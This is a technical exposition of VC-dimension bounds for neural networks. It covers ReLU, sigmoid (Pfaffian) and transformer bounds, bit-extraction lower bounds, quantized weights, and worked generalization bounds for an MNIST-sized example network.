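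For example, a network with two layers of ten 3 by 3 filters on a 28 by 28 image, followed by a sum over all positions, has 1,010 parameters, with S = 1,110 and r = 784. The bound is about 84,000. Leaving out the factor r, which accounts for the positions, would give about 41,500, or roughly half. Treating every copy of a weight as a separate parameter would overstate the bound, since the network would then have 791,840 parameters.

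### Whether later work has improved the rates

For ReLU networks, the O(WL log W) bound leaves little room for improvement, because the lower bounds match it up to a constant unless the number of layers L is almost as large as the number of parameters W. Work from 2026 still uses the bounds that Bartlett and colleagues published in final form in 2019. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) presents O(WL log W) as an improvement over the older quadratic bound at fixed depth. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) calls the bound sharp and applies it to networks of fixed width h, where it becomes L²h² log(Lh). *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (September 2026) describes the 2019 results as nearly tight.

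Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) derive almost the same rate another way in *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow*. They replace each layer with a nearby one from a finite list and count the resulting networks. For ReLU networks with bounded weight norms, their bound is within a factor of √L and logarithms of the 2019 bounds. This doesn't improve on the earlier results for ReLU networks, but the argument doesn't use linear pieces, so it also applies to other kinds of layers. They also checked every statement with the proof assistant Lean.

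The rates for higher-degree pieces are less settled, because the best known lower bound is the one for ReLU networks and the upper bounds are larger. These rates do not seem to have improved. Ni, Guo and colleagues (October 2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, needed a dimension bound for networks with activation max(0, x)^k. They used the results from 1998 and 1999, of order W² and L²W log W, which are slightly weaker than O(WL² + WL log W).

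The gap between upper and lower bounds can be wider for activation functions that are not piecewise polynomial. One example is modReLU, which is used in complex-valued networks. It adds a learned positive or negative amount to the absolute value of its input, replaces any negative result with zero, and keeps the input's direction. *Combinatorial Capacity of modReLU Complex Networks* (Altunören, 2026) proves an upper bound of order W² log W and a lower bound of order WL log(W/L), and leaves open which is closer to the true growth rate.

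## Deriving the bound for sigmoidal units

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has no breakpoints, so weight space has no cells on which a network of such units becomes a polynomial. Take the one-unit network again, with a sigmoid in place of the ReLU:

f(x) = v·σ(wx + b) + c.

Input 1 gets the label 1 when v/(1 + e^(−w−b)) + c > 0. The denominator is always positive, so multiplying by it gives the equivalent condition v + c(1 + e^(−w−b)) > 0. The exponential remains however finely we divide the weight space, so Warren's bound, which covers only polynomials, does not apply.

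Replacing the sigmoid with a staircase function does not give a bound on the VC dimension of the original network. About 1/Δ steps are enough to stay within Δ of the sigmoid everywhere, and Anthony and Bartlett give a VC dimension of order WL(L + log(WL/Δ)) for networks of such staircase units. But a label depends only on the sign of the output, so two networks whose outputs differ by a millionth can still label points differently.

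### Counting connected pieces

Warren's argument uses polynomials for only one purpose, which is to limit the number of connected pieces in the places where zero sets intersect. Any other functions with such a limit will do. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose a formula with s tests gives the label, and each test involves a smooth function of the W weights once the input is fixed. Choose up to W of these functions, possibly for different inputs, and prescribe a value for each. Suppose the weights that give these values never form more than B connected pieces, leaving aside degenerate cases that a tiny shift removes. Then the VC dimension is at most

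2·log₂B + (16 + 2·log₂s)·W.

For polynomials of degree d, B is about (2d)^W, and the result has the same form as the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem. Vidyasagar and Rojas (2018) point out in *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks with Polynomial Activation Functions* that any better count of the pieces immediately gives a better bound on the dimension. For sigmoids, we need to find B.

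### Pfaffian functions

Askold Khovanskii found suitable limits for functions that involve exponentials. The idea is easiest to see with one variable. A sum of k exponentials, a₁e^(λ₁w) + … + a_k·e^(λ_k·w), with different λ's and nonzero coefficients, has at most k − 1 zeros. Dividing the sum by e^(λ₁w) keeps its zeros and turns the first term into a constant, which differentiating then removes. A function's derivative has a zero between any two neighboring zeros of the function, so the function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Here the derivative has only k − 1 terms. Repeating this step k − 1 times leaves a single exponential, which has no zeros.

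The argument works because the derivative of an exponential can be written in terms of the exponential itself. A Pfaffian chain is a list of functions with a similar property, in that the derivatives of each function are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it in the list. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the members of such a chain.

The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent each form a chain by themselves, because σ′ = σ − σ² and tanh′ = 1 − tanh². The arctangent needs a chain of length two, starting with 1/(1 + x²). Smooth units in current use can also be expressed through chains. The SiLU, x·σ(x), is a polynomial in x and σ, and the GELU is x times the normal distribution function, which has a chain of length two. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues,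 2026) proves pseudo-dimension bounds for feedforward and residual networks with such units.

Sine and cosine are the standard examples of functions that are not Pfaffian on the whole real line, and *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) also lists them. The derivative of each involves the other, so neither can come first in a Pfaffian chain. No other chain works on the whole line either, because a Pfaffian function there has only finitely many isolated zeros, while sine and cosine have infinitely many.

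### The step that squares the number of exponentials

Khovanskii's theorem covers systems of equations in several variables that are polynomial in the variables and in q exponentials of linear functions of those variables. The proof removes the exponentials one at a time. Each step replaces an exponential with a new variable and adds a polynomial equation, which has the same role as the condition "the derivative is zero" in the one-variable argument.

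The degree of the added equation is about the sum of the degrees of all the equations already present. If the first added equation has degree S, the next has degree 2S, because the sum now includes S itself, and the one after that has degree 4S. Bézout's theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions of a polynomial system by the product of the degrees, so q removals multiply the bound by

S · 2S · 4S ⋯ 2^(q−1)·S = 2^(q(q−1)/2) · S^q.

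The logarithm of the first factor is q(q−1)/2, or about q²/2. For polynomials, the product of W factors of the same size had logarithm W·log d. Here each factor is twice the one before, so the logarithms grow linearly along the product and their sum is quadratic in q.

The result can be very loose. A constant plus ten exponentials in one variable has at most 10 zeros, but the formula gives an upper bound of 2^55, or about 3.6 × 10^16.

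The last step is to count the exponentials in a network. In a W-dimensional weight space, at most W zero sets can cross at one place, apart from degenerate cases. Each zero set corresponds to one input, and for each input every unit has its own weighted sum and therefore its own exponential, so q can be as large as WU. In a deep network, the exponents are not linear in the weights because they contain the outputs of other sigmoids. Karpinski and Macintyre handle this by introducing one variable for each unit's weighted sum and another for its output. Every exponent is then a single variable, and since the weights determine the new variables uniquely, the number of connected pieces does not change.

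With q = WU, log₂B is about (WU)²/2, and the theorem doubles it. The explicit version in Anthony and Bartlett, for networks whose output unit is a threshold unit, says that the VC dimension is at most

(WU)² + 11·WU·log₂(18·W·U²).

For the running network with sigmoids in its hidden layers, WU is about 17.8 million and the bound is about 318 trillion, or 3.6 billion per parameter. The ReLU bound was 3.86 million in total. Counting the possible settings of 32-bit parameters gives a bound of 2.84 million for any activation function, so for a network on a real computer this crude method gives a bound about 100 million times smaller than the sigmoid one. Keeping the weights within a fixed range also leads to a much smaller bound.

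Before this theorem, mathematicians knew only that the dimension of a sigmoid network was finite. Maass had listed as an open problem whether the dimension has a polynomial bound in the number of parameters.

The bound also grows much faster with network size than the one for ReLU networks. Widening both hidden layers from 100 to 200 units multiplies it by about 20, compared with 2.32 for ReLUs. Adding a third hidden layer of 100 units multiplies it by 2.8, compared with 1.53. Depth affects the bound mainly through W and U rather than as a separate factor. According to *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026), this is because the length of a network's Pfaffian chain grows with the number of hidden units, while depth raises only the degree of the polynomials in the chain, which appears inside a logarithm.

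Karpinski and Macintyre also sketch a proof that treats the whole network as a Pfaffian function of its weights. This proof covers other Pfaffian activation functions too, but its chain has two members for each unit and input, which makes the leading term four times as large.

### A lower bound of order W²

VC dimension can grow faster than W log W. Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, construct networks that shatter a number of points proportional to W². They begin with a network of threshold and linear units that takes as input a pair of whole numbers (x, y), each between 1 and r. It has r weights that are numbers between 0 and 1 with r binary digits each, and it outputs the x-th digit of the y-th of these weights. Each of the r² pairs has its own digit, so the weights can be chosen to give the pairs any labeling.

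The network uses threshold units to select the y-th weight and then reads its binary digits in turn. A threshold unit checks whether the number is at least 1/2, which gives the first digit. A linear unit doubles the number and subtracts that digit, which moves the next digit to the front. The construction uses 19r − 13 weights. With r = 1,000, a network with 18,987 weights shatters a million points.

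A sigmoidal unit can approximate both a threshold unit and a linear unit. A very large input weight makes it almost a threshold unit, while a very small one keeps it on a nearly straight part of its curve, and a later weight can scale the output back up. On a finite set of points, the errors can be made too small to change any label, and the number of weights at most doubles. The argument works for any activation function that has different limits at −∞ and +∞ and a nonzero slope somewhere.

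Because the network reads one digit after another, its depth grows with r. Anthony and Bartlett give a version in which the number of layers L can be chosen, with a VC dimension of at least ⌊L/2⌋·⌊W/2⌋. This lower bound is quadratic in W only when the depth is proportional to W. For shallower networks, constructions that use threshold and linear units also work with sigmoids, including one with a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). The table compares these lower bounds with the upper bound.

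| Sigmoid network | Largest known construction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of h units | W log W | (Wh)² |
| L layers | WL log(W/L) | (WU)² |
| Depth and number of units proportional to W | W² | W⁴ |

### Whether the gap has closed

In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre attributed the square in (WU)² to removing exponentials one at a time. They were working on a way to remove them all at once and expected it to replace (WU)² with WU. They could already do this for a network with a single weight, using a method that goes back to G. H. Hardy in 1912.

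No general improvement seems to have appeared. *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bezout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions* (2026) notes that very little is known about how tight Khovanskii's bound is. *Khovanskii's Bezout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions* (2026) gives a new proof and a refined count of connected components. For two-layer networks with real inputs, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) still lists W log W and (Wh)² as the best lower and upper bounds.

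The gap also matters for how many units a sigmoid network needs to compute the selection function, which takes a string of m bits and a position and returns the bit at that position. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that for networks of any depth and with any weights, the best known lower bound is still of order m^(1/4) and relies on the 1997 theorem.

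A fixed string only adds a constant to each unit's weighted sum, as a bias does. The string therefore affects a network with U units only through U numbers, and varying them must produce all 2^m labelings of the m positions. So m is at most the VC dimension of a network with U parameters and U units, which is at most of order U⁴. Pascal Koiran found sigmoid networks that compute the function with about √m units. If the dimension bound could be lowered to order U², the lower bound on the number of units would match his construction up to a constant factor.

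### Two layers and whole-number inputs

With one hidden layer and inputs from a limited range of whole numbers, a change of variables brings the polynomials back. Suppose the inputs are pixel values from 0 to 255. (Dividing them all by 255 changes nothing, because the weights can absorb the factor.) For a hidden unit with weights w₁, …, w₇₈₄ and bias b, let a_j = e^(−w_j) and a₀ = e^(−b). The exponential in the sigmoid is then

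a₀ · a₁^(x₁) ⋯ a₇₈₄^(x₇₈₄).

Since the x's are fixed whole numbers, this is a single product of powers of the new parameters, with degree at most 1 + 784 × 255 = 199,921. The network's score is a weighted sum of 100 fractions with such terms in their denominators, plus a constant. Multiplying the score by all 100 denominators, which are positive, preserves its sign and gives a polynomial of degree just under 20 million.

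The degree is enormous, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. For a network with 100 hidden units and 78,601 parameters, the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem with a single test gives a bound of about 4.5 million, or 57 per parameter. The general sigmoid bound for the same network is about 63 trillion.

Anthony and Bartlett give the bound 2W·log₂(60ND) for units with N inputs, each a whole number between −D and D. The polynomial degree in their proof is correct for one hidden unit, but clearing the denominators of h units multiplies it by up to h. The logarithm should therefore also include a factor of h, which adds about 13 to the bound per parameter for 100 units. The bound still grows linearly in W, up to logarithmic factors, as in Huang and Li's table.

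The substitution fails from the second hidden layer on because the inputs there are outputs of other sigmoids, so the exponents are no longer whole numbers. Restricting the inputs cannot remove the quadratic growth in deep networks, because Koiran and Sontag also give a version of their construction in which every input is 0 or 1.

### One parameter and infinite dimension

The sine class from the first section, which labels x with 1 when sin(wx) ≥ 0, has no limit B, and it can shatter m points for any m. The points x = 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(m−1) are one such set. Given any labeling of them, let c be the binary fraction whose i-th digit is 0 if the i-th label is 1, and 1 if the label is 0, with a final digit 1 added after the first m digits. Setting w = 2πc then produces that labeling.

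Multiplying c by 2^(i−1) moves its i-th digit to the first place after the point. The whole-number part only adds full turns, which don't change the sine. If that digit is 0, the remaining fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1/2, so the sine is positive. If it is 1, the fraction lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, so the sine is negative. For the labels 1, 0, 1 the digits are 0, 1, 0, so c is 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16. The sines at x = 1, 2 and 4 are then about 0.92, −0.71 and 1.

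This problem can hide in a function that looks just like a sigmoid. Anthony and Bartlett give the example

s(x) = σ(x) + c·x³·e^(−x²)·sin x

with a small positive constant c. It is smooth, tends to 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and bends the same way as the logistic function on each side of zero. But σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, so two hidden units can compute

s(wx) + s(−wx) − 1 = 2c(wx)³·e^(−w²x²)·sin(wx).

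For positive w and x this has the same sign as sin(wx), so a network with two hidden units has infinite VC dimension. This holds even when the difference between s and σ is arbitrarily small. Counting parameters therefore bounds the VC dimension only for functions that cannot oscillate without limit, even at a tiny amplitude.

Limiting the inputs also limits the capacity of sine networks. The construction above needs inputs up to 2^(m−1) for m points, so it works for at most ten points when the inputs are whole numbers up to 1,000. For two-layer sine networks on bounded whole numbers, Huang and Li prove that the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two classes, is at most of order W up to logarithms. In their experiments on adding numbers modulo p, sine networks generalized better than ReLU networks of the same size. A class of networks can therefore have infinite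 VC dimension on unlimited inputs and still perform well on a particular task.

### Finite dimension without a rate

Logicians use o-minimal structures to make precise the idea of functions that cannot oscillate without limit. An o-minimal structure is a family of sets that contains everything definable by polynomial inequalities and is closed under operations such as union, complement and projection. Its subsets of the line must all be finite unions of points and intervals. This rules out the sine on the whole line, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that adding the exponential function to the polynomials preserves o-minimality.

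*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* applies this to modern architectures. If every layer of a network is definable in the same o-minimal structure, then so is the whole network as a function of its inputs and weights. The class of functions it computes as the weights vary therefore cannot shatter arbitrarily large sets. The theorem covers convolution, attention, normalization and the usual activation functions, with weights of any magnitude. It covers recurrent networks only when they are unrolled for a fixed number of steps.

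For classification, the theorem bounds the number of examples needed for a gap of ε by a constant times (K + log(1/δ))/ε², where K depends only on the architecture. Because the theorem gives no formula for K, we cannot use it to tell whether doubling the width doubles the required data or multiplies it by a thousand, or to rank two architectures.

### Transformers and graph networks

Khovanskii's theorem does give rates for some of these architectures. Transformers with softmax attention weight the tokens of an input using exponentials. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that a fixed architecture of this kind reading T tokens has VC dimension at most of order T⁴.

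Attention computes one exponential for each pair of tokens in every layer and head, so the number of exponentials is of order T², and Khovanskii's bound squares it, giving a term of order T⁴. Transformers also contain ReLU-like units, whose on/off cases can raise the number of tests to as many as 2^(O(T)), but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. If the square could be removed, the bound would fall to order T², up to a logarithmic factor.

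The lower bound is only of order T. Dooley and colleagues construct a transformer that can compute any function of the number of ones in a string of T bits, given a suitable positional encoding (the vectors that mark each token's place). It can assign any labels to T + 1 strings with 0, 1, …, T ones, and so shatters them.

The bound behaves similarly for graph neural networks, which apply the same units at every node of a graph. In *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024) obtain a bound that grows with the square of the number of nodes, because each node adds its own exponentials.

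The T⁴ bound is loose, but it still limits what transformers can compute. Some functions of a string of length T depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in it. There are on the order of T⁵ different combinations of counts, and these functions can label them in every possible way. For long enough strings, T⁵ exceeds any constant multiple of T⁴, so no transformer of fixed size can compute all of these functions, whatever real numbers it uses as weights.

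## Checking whether the bound can be tightened

The upper bounds count sign patterns that no network produces, so the true VC dimension could be much smaller. For the toy network with two ReLU units, the bound was 62 and the true value was 2. To find out how far the upper bound can be tightened in general, we need a lower bound, which we get by finding a particular network and a set of points that it shatters. The upper bound is tight if some network shatters nearly as many points as the bound allows.

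### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

For piecewise-linear units, the best lower bounds come from bit extraction, which stores the desired labels as the binary digits of a few weights. Koiran and Sontag did this with threshold and linear units, and Bartlett and colleagues did it with ReLUs.

Suppose the network stores N numbers with D binary digits each. Its input has two blocks, of N and D entries, and each block contains a single 1 among zeros. The 1 in the first block selects a stored number, and the 1 in the second selects one of its digits. Each of the ND possible inputs selects a different digit, and the digits can be chosen freely, so the network shatters all ND inputs.

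For example, let the stored numbers be 0.101 and 0.011 in binary, and let the input blocks be (0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which select the third digit of the second number. The first layer is a single unit with the stored numbers as its weights, and it computes 0 × 0.101 + 1 × 0.011 = 0.011. The next layers extract the digits 0, 1 and 1 one by one, comparing with 1/2 and doubling as in Koiran and Sontag's network. The last two layers add each digit to the matching entry of the second block, subtract 1, apply a ReLU and sum the results. Only the selected digit can contribute a 1 to the sum, so the output equals that digit, which is 1.

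The comparison with 1/2 is the difficult step because it jumps from 0 to 1, while the output of a ReLU network is continuous. As *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) points out, no ReLU network can extract digits correctly on the whole interval from 0 to 1. But a number with D digits is never strictly between 1/2 − 2^(−D) and 1/2, so a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 inside this gap always gives the exact digit. For ten digits, the ramps of Bartlett and colleagues have slope 4,096.

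*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) instead writes the labels in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 1. A number that starts with 0 is at most 1/6, and one that starts with 1 is at least 1/3. A ramp of slope 6 is therefore enough to separate them, however many digits follow.

With N = 1,000 and D = 10, the construction of Bartlett and colleagues shatters 10,000 points with 53 layers, 132 units and 1,322 parameters. The first layer has 1,001 of the parameters, each of the ten reading steps has 28, and the last two layers together have 41. Only the 1,000 stored numbers change from one labeling to the next.

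### Reading several digits at once

Reading one digit at a time takes a fixed number of layers per digit, so L layers can read on the order of L digits. Storing about W numbers then gives a dimension of order WL. Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir proved a lower bound of this order in 1998 in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*.

The newer construction reads r digits in each step. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and uses a small subnetwork to detect whether the number lies in each part. The part that contains the number determines its first r digits. Each step takes five layers regardless of r, so a network of the same depth can read r times as many digits, but each step needs (11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2 parameters. The table applies the formula to networks with 53 layers and 100,000 parameters.

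| Digits per step | Digits per stored number | Parameters that store no labels | Points shattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 322 | 1.00 million |
| 4 | 40 | 2,662 | 3.89 million |
| 7 | 70 | 23,482 | 5.36 million |
| 8 | 80 | 49,142 | 4.07 million |

Beyond seven digits per step, the reading layers take up so many parameters that the number of points falls.

For the general rate, Bartlett and colleagues choose r so that 2^r is about √(W/L). The reading steps then use only a small fraction of the parameters when W is much larger than L, and each stored number can have of order L·log(W/L) digits. Nearly all the remaining parameters store numbers, so the VC dimension is

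Ω(WL log(W/L)),

which means at least a constant times WL log(W/L). Sakurai, in *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, had already announced a bound with a similar logarithm in the 1990s, but only outlined the proof.

### Why bit extraction can go no further

Reading the last of D binary digits means deciding whether a whole number between 0 and 2^D − 1 is even or odd. Bartlett and colleagues prove that having to compute this parity limits D. Suppose a piecewise-linear network takes a single number x and outputs its parity with an error below 1/2. As x goes from 0 to 2^D − 1, the output must cross 1/2 at least 2^D − 1 times. Each straight piece can cross it only once, so the output must have about 2^D pieces.

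Each layer can multiply the number of pieces by a factor that depends on how many connections it has. For a ReLU network with L layers and W parameters, the product of these factors is at most (24W/L)^L. Taking logarithms gives

D ≤ L·log₂(26W/L).

With 53 layers and 100,000 parameters, D can be at most 826, about twelve times the 70 digits in the table. The network can store at most W numbers, so bit extraction cannot give a lower bound above order WL log(W/L).

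For units with curved pieces, the same argument gives only the weaker limit that D is at most of order L² + L log(W/L), because a curved piece can cross 1/2 many times. Bartlett and colleagues write that closing the gap between WL log(W/L) and WL² + WL log W for such units will require a different technique. Their theorem doesn't quite show that a different technique is needed, since stored numbers with L² digits would be enough to reach WL².

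Similarly, Dooley and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed size reading T tokens cannot return an arbitrary requested digit of an input number if the digit's position grows faster than T⁴.

### Where the two bounds meet

The upper bound for piecewise-linear networks is of order WL log W and the lower bound is of order WL log(W/L), so they differ only inside the logarithm. If L is at most √W, then log(W/L) is at least half of log W, and the two bounds agree up to a constant factor. They still agree, with a larger constant, if L is at most W^0.99. When L is proportional to W, the lower bound is of order W², which matches Goldberg and Jerrum's older upper bound. The known rates differ only in the narrow range between these cases, and then only by a logarithmic factor.

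The bound of order WU is also tight. A network that reads one digit at a time uses on the order of D units, and if N is at least D, it has on the order of N parameters. The number of points it shatters, ND, is then of order WU.

Upper and lower bounds that agree up to a constant can still be far apart for a given network. For the network with 1,322 parameters, the explicit upper bound is about 1.17 million, which is 117 times the 10,000 points that the construction shatters. The lower bound also assumes that W is larger than some unspecified multiple of L, and results that build on it need the same condition. *How hard is learning to cut* (2025) notes this for neural networks that choose cutting planes, the extra constraints that speed up integer programming.

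These rates describe the architecture with the largest VC dimension for a given W and L. Other architectures, such as narrow threshold networks with few inputs, can have a much smaller VC dimension, but narrow ReLU networks do not. According to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), ReLU networks of a sufficiently large fixed width have a VC dimension of order L², even with a single input. This is the same order as WU, since W and U are both proportional to L.

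The bit-extraction theorem gives no lower bound for the running network because, as Bartlett and colleagues remark, its construction needs at least eight layers. An older idea does give one. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) cites a 1988 result by Eric Baum that one hidden layer of 100 threshold units can give any labels to 78,400 points with 784 coordinates, provided the points are in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than 784 of them.

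The running network can do the same with ReLUs. Given any 784 or fewer of the points, some hyperplane contains them and none of the others. Let z be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias that is zero exactly on this hyperplane. Then

max(0, 1 − C·max(0, z) − C·max(0, −z))

is 1 on the hyperplane and, if C is large enough, 0 at every other point in the set. This detector takes two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, so there is room for 50 of them, and together they can pick out any 39,200 points. In any labeling, one of the two labels applies to at most half of the 78,400 points. The detectors pick out those points, and the output unit gives them their label and everything else the opposite one.

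The running network's VC dimension is therefore at least 78,400, or 0.88 per parameter, so the upper bound of 3.86 million is at most 49 times too large.

### What the construction needs from inputs and weights

A tight bound on the VC dimension may still be a loose bound on the generalization gap of a trained network. The VC dimension depends on the inputs that are easiest to shatter, and it allows any setting of the weights. The inputs in the bit-extraction network don't resemble natural data, since each has 1,010 entries, only two of them nonzero. Training would also have to find weights in which every digit encodes a label.

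Special inputs matter less than special weights. Vardi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network of width 12 with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can fit any labels on any N points that lie within a bounded region and keep some minimum distance from each other. With L layers, about N/L parameters are enough, so up to logarithmic factors, fitting any such set takes no more parameters than shattering the most convenient set of N points.

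Their network projects the points onto a line and divides them into groups. For each group, it stores one number that encodes the points' positions and another that encodes their labels. Given an input, the network selects the two numbers for the input's group, reads positions until it finds the matching one, and then reads the corresponding label. For 10,000 points there are about 365 groups of 27 points, and the number that encodes a group's positions has more than 800 binary digits. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find such solutions.

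In the same networks, a change of 2^(−D) in the selected number can switch the output between 0 and 1, so a limit on the weight norms rules out large D at a fixed depth.

### Weights with a fixed number of bits

A fixed architecture with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) parameter settings, so its VC dimension is at most bW, whatever its depth and activation function. Vardi and colleagues show that if the class instead includes all networks with W connections, the choice of connections adds a term of order W log W to this bound.

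The cap is also close to what networks can achieve. Vardi and colleagues find that, when b is at most √N, a network with about N/b parameters of about b bits each can fit any N well-separated points, up to logarithmic factors. Fitting many more points than there are parameters therefore requires weights with many bits. Bit extraction also needs many bits, because it stores exactly one label per digit.

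With the number of bits per parameter b fixed, adding layers can increase the VC dimension only in proportion to the parameters they add. The VC dimension can grow by the extra factor L in the WL log W bound only if the precision of the weights grows with depth. In the table above, the network that shatters 5.36 million points needs stored numbers with 70 digits. With 32 bits per parameter, no network with 100,000 parameters can shatter more than 3.2 million points.

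For the running network, the cap with 32-bit parameters is 2.84 million, which is below the 3.86 million from the layer-by-layer theorem. With 64-bit parameters, the cap rises to 5.68 million and the theorem gives the smaller number. The two are equal at about 44 bits per parameter. The cap has no factor of depth, so it compares more favorably with the theorem for deeper networks.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that, to improve efficiency, developers are moving toward storing weights with fewer bits during training. It cites work that trained large language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1. If each of the example network's 88,701 parameters had only three possible values, its VC dimension would be at most 88,701 × log₂3, or about 141,000. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) also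 treat a network's capacity as linear in the number of parameters when their precision is finite.

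## Turning the dimension into a number for a given training set

The example network's VC dimension lies between 78,400 and 3.86 million. To see what this range implies about its errors, suppose the network trains on 60,000 images, the size of the standard MNIST training set of handwritten digits.

### The inequality for two classes

The bound for a finite class contains ln K, where K is the number of functions. For an infinite class, the growth function replaces K. The proof introduces a second sample of n fresh examples. If some classifier's training error is far from its true error, its errors on the two samples will probably differ too. This difference depends only on how the classifier labels the 2n examples, so the proof needs to consider only the labelings the class can produce on them, and the growth function at 2n limits their number. For each labeling, randomly swapping examples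 between the samples rarely produces a large difference, and the proof adds up the failure probabilities as before.

A refinement of the proof needs only the labelings of the n training inputs. Write Π(n) for the growth function. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class has a gap of at most

√(2·ln Π(n) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

If V is the VC dimension and n is at least V, Sauer's lemma says that Π(n) is at most (en/V)^V. This gives the form that Petersen and Zech state:

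√(2V·ln(en/V) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

As before, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which can be any distribution. Petersen and Zech give the example of someone who never buys coffee for less than a euro. This person's sample contains no information about cheap coffee, but they will rarely have to judge it. The class must also be fixed before anyone sees the data.

Training examples are often not independent. Digits by the same writer resemble each other, and shifted copies of an image are not independent examples, so the copies should not count toward n.

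### The running network with 60,000 examples

The upper bound on the dimension, 3.86 million, is 64 times the number of examples. Putting both into the last formula gives the square root of a negative number, because ln(en/V) is about −3.2. Sauer's lemma in this form doesn't apply when n is smaller than V. We then know only that Π(n) is at most 2^n, so the first term becomes √(2·ln 2) ≈ 1.18, however large V is. The second term is 0.005 for δ = 0.05. The bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

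For larger n, the first term depends only on the ratio n/V. It drops below 1 when n is 5.4 times V and reaches 0.1 when n is about 1,690 times V, which is 6.5 billion examples for the network in our running example.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, quote a version of the theorem with 8V·ln(2en/V) in place of 2V·ln(en/V). The 2n comes from counting labelings of 2n points, as in the proof with a second sample. The table compares both versions with the finite-class bound from the first section, for 32-bit parameters.

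| Bound | Value at n = 60,000 | Examples needed for a value of 1 | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC bound in Petersen and Zech | 1.18 | 21 million | 6.5 billion |
| VC bound in Yu and colleagues | 3.33 | 170 million | 33 billion |
| Finite class, 32-bit parameters | 4.05 | 980,000 | 98 million |

The finite-class bound needs far fewer examples than the others because it has a smaller constant and no factor ln(en/V), but it is still vacuous at 60,000 examples. The parameters take up 2.84 million bits, or 47 for each training image, while each label is a single bit. The bound would be 1.01 with two bits per parameter and 0.72 with one, which is still worse than the error rate of a coin flip.

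Better constants can't solve this. Suppose that every image has the label 0 and that pixel values vary continuously, so that 60,000 images are in general position with probability 1. The 50 detectors in the previous section can pick out 39,200 of the training images. A network that answers 0 where a detector is on and 1 everywhere else is then wrong on only 20,800 of the 60,000 training images. The regions where detectors are on can be as thin as we like, so the network is wrong on almost all new images, and the gap between its test and training error is close to 39,200/60,000, or 0.65.

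A bound that holds for all weights and every distribution must hold for this network too, so it can't be below 0.65 at 60,000 examples or below 0.1 with fewer than 392,000. This limit comes from the size of the class, and no proof technique can get below it without restricting the weights or the distribution.

### Real-valued outputs

For regression, the training error is an average loss, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the target. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning Regression*, reduces this case to classification. If the loss lies between 0 and M, its average is the integral, over t from 0 to M, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. The gap in average loss is therefore at most M times the largest gap in the frequency of the event "the loss exceeds t". Each such event is a yes-or-no classification, so the VC bound applies:

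gap ≤ M·√(2V·ln(en/V) / n) + M·√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here V is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, not of the network's outputs. The two are close for a ReLU network with squared error. The loss exceeds t if the output is above y + √t or below y − √t, where y is the target, so each example contributes two polynomials at the output layer instead of one. For the network in the running example, this raises R in the layer-by-layer theorem from 303 to 306 and increases the dimension bound by 0.1%.

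The loss must be bounded, but a ReLU network can produce arbitrarily large outputs, so its output is usually clipped to the range of the targets. Clipping cannot increase the pseudo-dimension. Mohri notes that bounds for unbounded losses need other assumptions, such as conditions on their moments. With targets and clipped outputs between 0 and 1, M is 1 and the sample sizes in the table barely change.

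Many papers go through covering numbers instead. A cover is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. If the outputs lie between −B and B, *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* bounds the size N of a cover by

ln N ≤ V·ln(2eBn/ε),

where V is now the pseudo-dimension of the network, and the 2022 paper measures distance only at the n training inputs. The finite-class argument then applies to the list, at the cost of an error of order ε.

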